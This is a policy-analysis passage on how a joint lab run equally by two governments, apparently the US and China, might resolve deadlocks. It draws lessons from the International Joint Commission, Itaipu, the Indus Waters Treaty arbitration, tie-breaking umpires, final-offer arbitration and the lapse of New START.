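The International Joint Commission (IJC) has three American and three Canadian members. The United States and Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign relations, created it in the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. The commissioners decide whether to approve dams and other works that change water levels across the border, and they advise on other problems the two governments send them. At least four of the six have to agree.

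Article VIII of the treaty covers applications to build. If the commissioners split evenly, each side reports separately to its own government, and the two governments try to settle the matter. The treaty provides no further step if they fail. Since the dam needs approval, it presumably stays unbuilt.

Article X lets the governments refer any dispute to the commission for a binding decision, if both consent. If the commission splits evenly, an umpire decides. The method of choosing the umpire comes from the 1907 Hague Convention on settling international disputes. The governments first try to agree on a third country to name the umpire. If they can't, each picks a different country, and those two countries choose the umpire together. If the two countries haven't agreed within two months, each proposes two candidates who are not nationals of the disputing countries, and one of the four is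 chosen by lot.

Schornack and Nevin report in *The International Joint Commission* that neither government has ever used Article X. They counted 118 cases up to about 2005, made up of 61 applications and 57 requests for advice. The commissioners split along national lines and sent separate reports in only two of these cases, both about the same group of rivers between Montana and the Canadian prairies. In 1927 the United States asked the commission to reopen its 1921 order dividing the water of the St. Mary and Milk rivers, and the Canadian commissioners refused. The tie left the order in force, which favoured Canada because it preferred the existing division.

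Two splits in 118 cases is a remarkable record, even allowing for Schornack's position as chair of the commission's American section. But the governments chose which disputes to send, and most of the advice was not binding. The governments also took some hard cases elsewhere. After the United States rejected the commission's advice on smoke from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, the two governments set up a separate tribunal in 1935 with a Belgian chairman. Canada accepted the tribunal's rulings and paid.

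Schornack and Nevin also credit conditions that the commissioners didn't create. Rivers cross the border in both directions, so a country that is upstream in one dispute will be downstream in another and has reason to be fair. The commissioners can also take as long as they need. American and Chinese delegates might have a similar reason to be fair if each country hosted half of the lab's chips, but they would rarely have as much time.

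### Itaipu's frozen budget

Brazil and Paraguay each own half of the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, under a treaty signed in 1973. Its board has six members from each country, plus one representative of each foreign ministry, according to Rádio Cultura Foz (2023).

In February 2023 the dam's operators finished paying off its construction debt. Debt payments had taken almost 70 per cent of an annual budget of about $3.5 billion, Brasil de Fato reported, so the two governments had a large saving to divide. Brazil, which uses most of the power, wanted a lower tariff, while Paraguay wanted a higher one to pay for public investment. The tariff had fallen to $16.71 per kilowatt a month in 2023, and Paraguay proposed returning it to the 2022 level of $20.75.

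Brazil and Paraguay had no deal on Itaipu's tariff when 2024 began. Paraguayan administrators held up the budget from January, presumably to put pressure on Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). Itaipu acknowledged in court that nobody could authorise spending without a tariff. In earlier deadlocks its executives had adopted "extraordinary provisional procedures" to keep paying bills, but this time employees missed holiday pay. A Brazilian labour judge ordered Itaipu to pay January salaries on time and froze some of its money to make sure it did. The board released funds in February, but only until the end of March. In April, according to The Brazilian Report, an internal email told officials not to commit any spending "even if the system allows it".

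The Itaipu dam kept generating electricity during the dispute. Rádio Cultura Foz (2024) reported that it was about to pass three billion megawatt-hours of total output on 9 March. Output for the year fell by 20 per cent, which the company put down to low water. Itaipu still supplied 80 per cent of Paraguay's electricity and 6 per cent of Brazil's, according to Business Moment. Neither government could have carried out a threat to shut the dam down without hurting its own consumers, and Paraguay would have suffered most.

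The board approved a tariff of $19.28 on 9 May, for 2024 to 2026. That was about 64 per cent of the way from Brazil's figure to Paraguay's. But ANEEL's *Tarifa de Itaipu* (2025), a presentation by Brazil's electricity regulator, shows that the Brazilian side put $293.84 million towards covering the difference, which in effect kept the price for Brazilian consumers at $16.71. The governments could raise the tariff without raising Brazil's electricity bill because they were also bargaining over how to spend the dam's revenue. *Brazil heralds Itaipu dam tariff agreement, Paraguay says deal not yet done* (Fucuchima and Desantis, 2024) reports that Paraguay would also gain the right to sell surplus power directly on the Brazilian market.

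Brazil and Paraguay have yet to settle the larger question of Annex C, the part of the treaty that sets the dam's financial terms, including the rules for Paraguay's surplus. It came up for revision in 2023, after fifty years. Paraguay suspended the talks in 2025 over alleged Brazilian spying. By September 2026 they had stalled again, and the price of power was also unsettled (Silva, 2026, *Paraguay's Power Utility Plans 22% Investment Cut; Itaipú Dam Talks Paused*). In November, after Pedro Alliana had replaced Paraguay's ousted president, the governments agreed to fix the next tariff by 31 December and leave Annex C until 2027, according to 5Días' *Itaipú definirá su tarifa antes del 31 de diciembre con Brasil*. *Alliana y Lula acuerdan reunión en Brasilia para avanzar sobre tarifa* (La Nación, 2026) reports that their negotiators are due to meet in Brasília on 16 December. A former Itaipu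 board member told Bogarín (2026), in *Itaipú*, that Brazil's newly elected Congress would not approve a revision even if the governments signed one.

If an AI lab with two equal members deadlocked, models already in use could keep running while nobody could order chips or pay contractors. That would depend on both governments needing the models. If only one used them, the other could shut them down and lose little.

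### Neutral members and lots

Governments have often added someone to a panel to prevent an even split. The losing side's reaction has varied a good deal.

| Body | Who chose the deciding member | Did the loser accept the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Treaty commission on debts | A lot, which fell on a Briton | No, the Americans walked out |
| Jay Treaty commission on shipping | A lot, which fell on an American | Yes, after a long interruption |
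| Alaska boundary tribunal, 1903 | Nobody; one British appointee sided with the Americans | Britain did; the two Canadian members refused to sign |
| Iran–US Claims Tribunal, from 1981 | The two sides' members jointly, or an outside authority | Mostly, with money set aside in advance |
| Brčko tribunal, 1996–99 | The president of the International Court of Justice | Bosnian Serb leaders objected, but outsiders enforced it |

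Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, Britain and the United States set up two five-member commissions to settle money claims. Each government named two members, and those four had to agree on the fifth. If they couldn't, each side proposed a name and they drew lots. In Philadelphia, where British merchants were claiming debts from before the American Revolution, the draw produced a British majority. The commission could not act unless a member from each side attended, so the Americans stopped it in 1799 by leaving. In 1802, the United States agreed to pay a lump sum of £600,000. In London, the draw gave the Americans a majority on claims over ships that Britain had seized. Britain suspended that commission after the Philadelphia walkout but later let it finish, and paid more than $10 million.

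Drawing lots between two partisan candidates always selects a partisan. The Hague procedure avoids this by excluding nationals of either disputing country, so the draw only decides which candidate from another country becomes umpire.

Leaving the disputed question itself to chance could still help the members to agree. Take A and B again, who want 10 and 4 units of training, and suppose that each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. If a coin toss decides between 10 and 4, each side loses either 0 or 36, for an average of 18. If they agree on 7, each loses 9. Both would prefer any deal between about 5.8 and 8.2 to the toss. But the threat of a toss works only if both would go through with it, and a government that thinks a training run could kill its citizens won't leave the decision to a coin.

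The Alaska boundary tribunal had six members, three from each side, and no umpire. President Theodore Roosevelt had let the British know that he might impose the American line by force if the tribunal deadlocked. Lord Alverstone, England's most senior judge, voted with the three Americans on the main points. Canadians were furious, but Britain accepted the line. A panel with two equal sides can therefore reach a majority if its members vote as individuals. An American or Chinese official who voted with the other side on AI would probably soon be replaced.

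The Iran–US Claims Tribunal has three Iranian members, three American members and three from other countries. If the two sides' members can't agree on the neutral ones, an outside authority appoints them. Relations were so bad in 1984 that two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and the tribunal stopped work for months. But it has since settled nearly all of its roughly 4,000 claims. Iran had placed $1 billion in an account at a Dutch bank to pay successful American claimants, so they didn't have to rely on Iran's willingness to pay after each ruling. However, Iran later failed to keep the account at the agreed minimum.

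After the war in Bosnia, both the Bosnian Serbs and the Bosniak–Croat federation wanted the town of Brčko. Each side named one arbitrator, but they could not agree on a third, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed an American lawyer, Roberts Owen. Under the tribunal's rules, Owen's view was final if there was no majority. In 1999 he alone signed an award making Brčko a self-governing district that belonged to both sides. The Bosnian Serb prime minister resigned in protest, but an international supervisor and NATO-led troops were already there, and the district came into being a year later.

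In all these cases, the loser's acceptance seems to have depended more on whether it could still block the outcome than on the umpire's neutrality. The Americans in Philadelphia could stop the commission by leaving, while the Bosnian Serbs could not stop the troops. Nobody could send troops to enforce a ruling on an American or Chinese data centre, but the founders could give the umpire part of the key to the model's weights. Under the secret-sharing method that Forethought suggests for its lab, the two governments and the umpire could each hold one share, and any two shares would unlock the weights. Either government could then unlock them with the umpire's help, but not alone. This would not stop a government that had already made an unencrypted copy.

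### The chair's extra vote

A body can break a tie without an outsider by giving one member a casting vote. The president of the International Court of Justice has one. In 1966, after the judges split 7–7, the president used it to dismiss a case by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa's rule in Namibia. The result damaged the court's reputation in Africa for years. In a lab with two equal members, whichever side permanently held the casting vote would win every contested question, so the founders would probably rotate it.

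When a tie-breaking chair rotates between the two sides, each side has reason to time disputed decisions for its own term. Suppose A chairs the lab in 2027 and B in 2028. A wants to start a four-month training run, but B wants a year of tests first. A can win any vote in 2027, but B can stop the run as soon as it takes the chair.

| Date of the vote | Share of the run finished when B takes over |
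|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | 100% |
| 1 October 2027 | 75% |
| 1 November 2027 | 50% |
| 1 December 2027 | 25% |
| January 2028 or later | None, because B now decides |

Every month of delay saves B a quarter of the run. B will ask for more data, dispute the agenda and perhaps stay away from meetings, while A will push for a vote before the safety results are in. In 2028 they swap roles, and if B then proposes a ban on large runs, A will stall until it gets the chair back.

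Both sides would do better with a steady 7 units of training a year than by alternating between 10 and 4. Using the same squares as before, each side's average loss is 9 at a steady 7 and 18 when the amount alternates. But A would have to accept 7 in 2027 and trust B to choose 7 rather than 4 in 2028. If the agreement ends after 2028, A has no later turn in which to retaliate, so it expects B to choose 4 and chooses 10 in 2027. A longer agreement makes the compromise more plausible, though a model finished in A's year would still exist in B's.

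If two sides take turns holding the casting vote, the outcome of a tie depends on whose turn it is. This seems safe only for decisions that the next chair can reverse, which excludes publishing model weights and probably starting the largest training runs. If they divide authority by subject instead, the timing doesn't matter. A 1960 treaty between India and Pakistan gave each country three rivers of the Indus basin, although they have still disputed the details. Equal owners of companies use similar arrangements. In a joint lab, the more cautious side could have the final say on pauses and the other on spending. They would then argue over which subject a question belonged to, such as whether cancelling a chip order is a spending decision or a pause.

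### Who could break a tie over frontier AI?

An umpire would need to understand the technology, be allowed to see secret material and have the trust of both governments. It's hard to think of anyone who meets all three conditions. Many of the people who know how to train the largest models work for American or Chinese companies or own shares in them. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and China is unlikely to be more generous. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release, but Britain is a close American intelligence ally. Singapore works with both countries and has its own AI safety institute, but the institute has less experience with the most capable systems. A retired international judge might be acceptable to both sides but couldn't assess a dangerous-capability test without help.

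The founders could make the umpire's job easier by narrowing the question from whether a run is safe to whether a model exceeded a score that both governments had set before the test. Equal numbers of American and Chinese engineers would run the test and report jointly, much as the IJC's balanced study teams establish the facts before the commissioners vote. The umpire would decide only if the engineers disagreed, and could inspect the results on site without holding the weights. The umpire's access would then come from the founding agreement rather than from ordinary clearances. The cautious side might object that a test score doesn't capture everything it worries about, and some disputes will be about what the score leaves out.

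The umpire also has to be in place before the dispute. Brčko's final award came more than two years after the original deadline. The Hague procedure gives the two chosen countries two months to agree on an umpire, by which time a four-month training run could be half over. A standing umpire could rule within days. But if both governments had to approve every successor, either could bring back the deadlock by rejecting all candidates, as the United States did with judges at the WTO. Choosing successors by lot from a list of foreign candidates, agreed when the lab was founded, would at least fill the post.

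## Do escalation, mediation and arbitration work between states?

Few international agreements appoint a permanent third party to decide disputes. Most rely on an escalation ladder, in which the members' own officials try to settle a dispute first, more senior people take over if they fail, and outsiders come in last.

| Step | Who decides | How long it takes | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
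| Working level | Engineers and officials from each side | Days or weeks | Only if they agree |
| Senior officials | Agency heads or ambassadors | Weeks or months | Only if they agree |
| Ministers | The governments | One meeting, or years | Only if they agree |
| Mediator | The governments, with an outsider's proposals | Three months under ITER's rules; often years | Only if they accept it |
| Technical expert | The expert | 21 months for one Indian dam | Yes, if the agreement makes it binding |
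| Arbitration or court | The arbitrators or judges | Commonly two to four years | Yes |

Escalation helps when lower-level negotiators lack the authority to concede. A minister, unlike an engineer, can offer another government money in return for an extra month of safety tests. But escalation can also make agreement harder, because officials who expect ministers to take over may save their concessions for later, and ministers usually have to concede in public.

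In 2001 Russia sold an American businessman, Dennis Tito, a seat on a flight to the International Space Station. The other partners objected on safety grounds, and in March his Russian crewmates refused to train in Houston without him. On 24 April, four days before launch, the partners agreed to let him fly, with conditions on liability. Talks between the space agencies were enough to settle the dispute, but Russia owned the rocket and could probably have launched him anyway.

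A mediator can propose terms that nobody asked a court to consider. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands in the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. Argentina declared the award void and came within hours of invading in December 1978. Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate, and under the resulting 1984 treaty Chile kept the islands while Argentina got most of the sea rights it wanted. Reaching that settlement took almost six years and a change of government in Argentina. Mediators can also fail, as they did over the joint Franco-German fighter aircraft.

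### The dispute articles of four joint projects

The closest existing models for a joint AI lab are ITER, CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the International Space Station. Their founding agreements differ mainly in whether one member can force another to accept a binding ruling.

| Agreement | First step | If that fails | Can one member force a ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (2006), Article 25 | Consultation | The council's chair, or a neutral council member, mediates; then any procedure the parties agree on | No |
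| CERN (1953), Article XI | Good offices of the council | The International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method | Yes |
| ESA (1975), Article XVII | Settlement through the council | Three arbitrators: each side names one, and those two choose the chair | Yes |
| Space station (1998), Article 23 | Talks between agencies, then governments | Conciliation, mediation or arbitration, if the parties agree | No |

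ITER's mediator has to call a meeting within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60. According to ITER's *Settlement of disputes*, members can otherwise choose the method and the procedure, so a member that prefers the status quo can refuse arbitration.

The agreements also cover different kinds of dispute. ITER's article applies to any issue connected with the agreement, and the space station's applies to any matter arising from the cooperation. Rulings are compulsory at CERN and ESA, but only in disputes over how to interpret or apply the convention. Governments have accepted binding rulings on their existing commitments while keeping control over future decisions.

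No arbitration or court case between members under any of the four articles is publicly known. For ITER and the space station, this is weak evidence about whether arbitration would work, because the accused member could refuse it. The lack of cases is more informative at CERN, where no member has taken another to the International Court of Justice in about seventy years. Members have probably preferred to protect a long working relationship, and CERN's council can settle most questions by majority vote. The space station partners also promised not to sue each other for most damage, which removed an obvious source of claims.

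ITER's members did not use arbitration even when one of them broke a promise. For 2008, the US Congress provided only $10.7 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for the project. The other members complained and waited, and American funding later resumed. A ruling against the United States would have been awkward because ITER still needed American money and parts.

### The three tiers of the Indus treaty

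India and Pakistan have used their dispute procedure much more. They signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 after eight years of mediation by the World Bank, which also helped raise nearly $900 million for new dams and canals. Pakistan got most of the water from the three western rivers. India, which is upstream, may build hydroelectric plants on those rivers within limits on the plants' design and storage.

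Disputes over these plants start in a commission with one member from each country. If the two commissioners disagree, either can refer questions on listed technical subjects to a neutral expert, who must be an engineer. Other disputes can go to a seven-member court of arbitration. Each government names two members, and the other three are outsiders. If the governments can't agree on who should choose the outsiders, they draw lots among office-holders such as the UN secretary-general and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rulings by the expert and the court are binding.

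For half a century this worked fairly well. When the commissioners could not agree on the Salal dam, their governments took over and settled the dispute in 1978, with India accepting lower spillway gates. In 2007 a Swiss engineer decided the dispute over the Baglihar dam. He upheld most of India's design but cut the storage by about 13 per cent, and both governments accepted the decision. In 2013 a court of arbitration let India divert water through its Kishenganga plant if it left at least nine cubic metres a second in the river, and India built the plant on those terms.

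The two binding tiers had meanwhile disagreed about flushing silt out of reservoirs through low outlets. The Baglihar expert had accepted outlets for this purpose, but the 2013 court ruled that India could not empty future reservoirs to flush them, because control over the outlets might also let it hold back Pakistan's water. India therefore had reason to prefer an expert, and Pakistan a court.

In 2015 Pakistan asked for a neutral expert on the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. In August 2016 it asked for a court instead. India asked for an expert that October. According to The Wire, the World Bank, which had a role in both appointments, paused them in December so that the two governments could find another way. They didn't, and in March 2022 the Bank announced that it would resume both.

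The expert, Michel Lino, was appointed on 13 October 2022. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, he signed his terms on 2 May 2023, after both governments had signed them. India took part in his proceedings but boycotted the court, arguing that the treaty did not allow two cases on the same questions. The court ruled unanimously in July 2023 that it had the power to hear Pakistan's case, and Lino decided in January 2025 that he had the power to hear India's.

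Under the treaty, a question can't go to the court while an expert is dealing with it. But the rule wasn't clear enough about what should happen if one government asked for an expert and the other asked for the court before anyone had been appointed. The partners in a joint AI lab could have the same argument over whether a disputed test result is a technical question or a breach of their agreement. It would be safer to name one person who must choose the tier within, say, two days, and to allow no appeal.

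### India holds the treaty in abeyance

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India said it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up supporting cross-border terrorism. It later stopped taking part in the neutral expert's proceedings too.

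The court continued the case without India. In June 2025 it ruled that India could not suspend the case on its own, because one party cannot end a court's jurisdiction once it exists, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*. In August the court issued an award on the general interpretation of the treaty, and in May 2026 it issued another on how much water the plants may store.

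On 31 August 2026 the court held unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force, that neither country could suspend it alone and that "abeyance" had no technical meaning in international law. It also barred India from raising the dam wall and water intake at Ratle above certain levels until 90 days after the expert's final decision. The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) gives July 2027 as the latest date for that decision. India must also keep reporting on its construction schedule, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

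India replied that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect" on its projects. In October, Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged. So at the end of 2026 the court considers the treaty in force, India considers it suspended, and nobody can make India comply.

The legal position has changed more than the rivers have. *17 months after abeyance* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that India still has too few reservoirs on the western rivers to use much more of their water. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that India has more freedom to work on river projects, but that large-scale storage or diversion is years away. The time it takes to build a dam protects Pakistan for now. But a government that suspended its membership of a joint AI lab might already have the data centre and a copy of the weights, so its partners could have days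 rather than years to respond.

The attack prompted India's decision, but India had been trying to revise the treaty since January 2023, citing population growth, clean energy and terrorism. Pakistan preferred the existing terms, and the treaty can change only if both governments agree. This is Scharpf's joint-decision trap. Arbitration cannot resolve it, because a tribunal that applies an old agreement correctly will keep confirming the terms one side wants to change. An AI lab's rules would probably go out of date faster than a river treaty, so a member could much sooner face the same choice between obeying and leaving.

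### Legal disputes and policy disputes

Labour lawyers distinguish disputes about rights, such as an employer withholding a pay rise that the contract promises, from disputes about interests, such as a disagreement over next year's wages after the contract has expired. A judge can settle the first kind by reading the contract, but in the second kind there is no promise to enforce.

Members A and B had both kinds of dispute about Monday's training run. The legal question was whether their spring schedule had already authorised the run. An arbitrator could compare the schedule with the founding agreement, look at how the members had treated earlier schedules and give reasons that both governments could check. The policy question was whether another month of safety tests would be worth the delay. That depends on how much risk each country's citizens should bear, and the arbitrator has no better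 claim to decide that than the governments do.

The statute of the International Court of Justice allows the court to decide a case by what it considers fair, rather than by law, if both parties agree. No government has ever used this option, presumably because governments want to be able to predict the range of rulings before they accept a judge, and a legal text narrows that range.

Where the line falls between the two kinds of dispute depends on how the agreement is worded. An arbitrator applying "The lab shall train models responsibly" would have to make policy under the name of interpretation, while one applying "No run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP without two thirds of the votes" would mostly have to check facts. Scher and colleagues use numerical limits in their draft treaty partly to avoid arguments over qualitative wording. But precise rules cover less, and most of the decisions likely to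 deadlock a lab, such as the next budget or a larger run, are ones the founders deliberately left open.

### Experts and final offers

Expert determination is narrower still. The parties ask a specialist to settle one technical fact and agree in advance to accept the answer, as India and Pakistan did over Baglihar. In an AI lab, the expert might decide how many operations a run used or whether a model passed an agreed test. This should be faster than arbitration because the expert hears fewer legal arguments. But the Baglihar engineer had to interpret the treaty before he could judge the dam, and an expert judging a model's test would soon have to decide whether the model passed if it behaved differently on a second attempt.

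Arbitrators sometimes settle policy disputes, mostly about money. Some American states forbid police to strike and send disputes over police pay to arbitration instead. If the arbitrator is expected to split the difference, each side has reason to make an extreme demand. Final-offer arbitration is meant to prevent this. Each side submits one proposal, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. Major League Baseball has used this method for players' salaries since 1974.

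The tax treaty between the United States and Canada uses final-offer arbitration. If officials cannot agree within about two years how to divide a company's taxable profit, a three-member board generally has six months to choose one government's proposed figure. The board gives no reasons and sets no precedent, which makes losing easier to accept.

A simple model shows how far final offers move towards each other. Suppose A and B again want 10 and 4 units of training, and every unit matters equally to them. Neither knows exactly what the arbitrator thinks best, but both expect it to follow a bell curve centred on 7, with standard deviation *σ*. The arbitrator chooses the closer offer. If A raises its offer by a small amount *δ*, it gains *δ*/2 on average, because it wins half the time. But its chance of winning falls by *δ*/2 times the height of the curve at 7, which is 1/(*σ*√(2π)), and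 each lost win costs it the whole gap between the offers. The gain and the loss balance when the gap is

*σ*√(2π) ≈ 2.5*σ*.

| Uncertainty about the arbitrator (*σ*) | B's offer | A's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |

With a predictable arbitrator, both sides make moderate offers and have little reason not to settle. When *σ* is 3, each side asks for what it wants, and the result is equally likely to be 4 or 10. Baseball arbitrators can compare a player's salary with those of similar players, which keeps *σ* low. Nobody has a comparable list of safe training runs. Final-offer arbitration therefore looks more useful for setting a lab's budget or dividing its computing time than for deciding whether a dangerous run should happen.

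### How long the cases last

The times below run from the request to the ruling, except where stated.

| Proceeding | Time | What the losing side did |
|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand*, interim order, 1999 | 1 day | The United States did not comply |
| Kishenganga, interim order, 2011 | 3½ months | India complied |
| Ratle, interim order, 2026 | 4 months from the end of the hearing | India rejected it |
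| Baglihar, neutral expert, 2005–07 | 21 months from appointment | Both governments accepted the decision |
| *Nicaragua v. United States*, 1984–86 | 2 years 3 months | The United States left the case and paid nothing |
| *Philippines v. China*, 2013–16 | 3 years 6 months | China took no part and rejected the award |
| Kishenganga, court of arbitration, 2010–13 | 3 years 7 months | India accepted the required river flow |
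| Kishenganga and Ratle, neutral expert, from 2016 | 10 years 9 months, if he rules in July 2027 | Not yet known |

These cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't be used to estimate a compliance rate. But the two governments most likely to matter in a joint AI lab have each rejected a major ruling, and neither faced consequences serious enough to make it reverse its position.

Scher and colleagues want disputes to move much faster. Their draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the article, allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five may be too long. If the treaty's council orders a surprise inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. However, the draft sets no deadline for the council to reach a ruling.

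Cases that take years would be too slow for most disputes about a particular model, such as whether the members should have released it, because its successors would make the question unimportant long before the ruling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, 73 days later, on 5 February 2026. At that pace, a company would release about nine more models during a case as long as Baglihar and about eighteen during one as long as the first Kishenganga arbitration.

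Some of the delay is avoidable. The World Bank paused proceedings in the current Indus dispute for more than five years, before either the expert or the court had started work. Commercial arbitration can move quickly when its rules require it. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives an emergency arbitrator five days to issue a temporary order. An AI lab could keep a panel of arbitrators on call, with their terms already signed and their access to secret material arranged. It would be much harder to hear evidence on a frontier model, test the model and write a reasoned final award within five days.

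### What happens while the case runs

Courts and tribunals can issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that set what the parties may do until a final ruling. In a fast-moving dispute, such an order may in effect decide the case. For example, if a tribunal lets a four-month training run continue but takes a year to rule on whether the run was lawful, the model will be finished months before the ruling.

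The two Indus orders on construction show how a tribunal can limit a project during a dispute without halting it. In 2011, while the court considered the Kishenganga plant, it let India continue with tunnels and temporary works but forbade permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent restoration of the river's full flow. The 2026 order on Ratle similarly limits how high India may build, because a finished wall would be difficult to redesign. However, a document in the neutral expert's case, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, quotes a complaint that work at Ratle sped up after India suspended the treaty.

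At an AI lab, the same approach would let engineers keep testing existing models and save a checkpoint of the disputed one, but would forbid anyone to copy its weights or release it. It is harder to say whether the training run should be allowed to continue, because the lab can delete the model after an adverse ruling only if it still controls every copy. The temptation to keep a copy will also grow with the usefulness of the finished model.

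Even a fast court order can fail. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The court ordered a stay within a day, but Arizona executed him that evening. Two years later the court ruled that its interim orders are legally binding.

The founding agreement could pause work automatically when a member files a claim, without waiting for a tribunal, but this would tempt members to file weak claims just to stop the work. Domestic courts often address this problem by requiring anyone who seeks a temporary order to promise to pay for the damage if they lose. Under that rule, if idle chips cost the lab $20 million a month, B would owe $60 million after a three-month pause that the tribunal found unjustified. A might think that too little if a rival had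 overtaken the lab in those three months, while a smaller member might be unable to risk the money even when its safety objection was sound. The founders could scale the payment to each member's share of the budget and limit the pause to 30 days, but they would still have to specify whether training resumes on day 31 if the arbitrators haven't ruled.

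## What happens when an agreement expires before it is renewed?

The Indus Waters Treaty has no end date and stays in force until India and Pakistan replace it, so India had to claim a right to suspend it and then ignore a court that disagreed. If an agreement has an end date, a government that dislikes it can wait for it to expire.

A sunset clause ends a power, mandate or agreement on a set date unless the members renew it. It forces them to review rules they wrote when they knew less, such as a limit on training runs that better training methods have made outdated. Under continuation, a single member can keep such a limit in force, but under a sunset clause its supporters need everyone to agree to it again. An end date also makes joining easier, because a government that would reject a permanent cap on training may accept a five-year one.

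The drawback is that if renewal needs unanimity, one member can end the arrangement by doing nothing. It doesn't have to break a rule, propose an alternative or give a reason, and it can demand something in return for its consent each time. Frequent renewals make this worse. Suppose a lab has five members and each has a 2 per cent chance of blocking any given renewal, independently of the others. The chance that the lab survives *k* renewals is

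0.98⁵ᵏ.

Over ten years, the lab's chance of surviving every renewal is 36 per cent if renewals are annual and 82 per cent if they are every five years. The real difference is probably smaller, because a government has more reasons to object after five years than after one. Even so, founders who want frequent reviews would do better to hold them without making the lab's existence depend on the result.

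### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country to deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and was to last ten years. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database (2010) allowed the two governments to extend it by no more than five years. Either could withdraw on three months' notice, but only by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Neither had to give a reason for letting the treaty expire.

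The treaty nearly expired in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Trump administration offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a warhead freeze, but Russia refused. Joe Biden became president on 20 January and agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline. Both administrations faced the same deadline, so the change of president probably mattered more than time pressure.

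That used up the extension. The United States had needed only an exchange of diplomatic notes to agree to it, but a new treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data about its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that the United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures, while Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits. American officials later found no large-scale Russian activity above those limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

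On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had still received no formal response on 4 February 2026. The treaty expired the next day, and Trump posted that the United States should negotiate a better one rather than extend it. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says Trump turned the offer down. That fairly describes his post, though the United States never formally answered.

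In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) quotes with approval the administration's reasons for letting the treaty lapse. The administration argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty, so keeping it would have bound only the United States, and that China was building up its forces without any limit. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, counted six categories of weapons, long-range and shorter-range for each of three countries, and said that New START covered only two of them, RFE/RL reported. The claim that only the United States would have been bound looks overstated, because Russia had mostly kept to the treaty's numerical limits. The omission of China is a stronger point, and a sunset clause is meant to give members a chance to act on changes like China's buildup.

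Expiry didn't produce a better treaty, though. In February the United States proposed talks that included China, but China refused to take part in disarmament negotiations at that stage. In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START's predecessor had also expired without a replacement in force, in December 2009, but by then the two governments had nearly finished negotiating New START, and they signed it four months later.

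Both countries may still be within the old limits. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe them as long as the United States did. Russian and American negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding a few days earlier, but neither government has announced one. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) treats the Russian promise as still in effect in November. In the last counts they exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 missiles and bombers and Russia had 540, both below the limit of 700.

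The United States has also begun preparing to exceed the limits if a president decides to. Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and bombers, but it is much harder to tell from outside how many warheads a missile carries. If either government believed the other was adding warheads, it could not check through inspections, and no treaty would stop it from adding its own.

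Physical constraints give both sides some time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads across its submarine fleet. A lapsed limit on AI training would give less warning, because a government with a suitable data centre could start a larger run the same day.

### A conference that could only extend

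The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, nearly had an ordinary sunset clause. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and some other governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while other countries kept them. As a compromise, Article X(2) required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

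This wording made immediate expiry very unlikely. The governments could choose only between kinds of extension. The text did not provide for the treaty to lapse if they chose neither, so the treaty's supporters could argue that it remained in force until the conference decided. The majority's decision would also bind the minority without another round of ratification, so no single government could end the treaty by refusing to renew it. The main danger was a single fixed extension, because the treaty might have ended permanently when that extension ran out.

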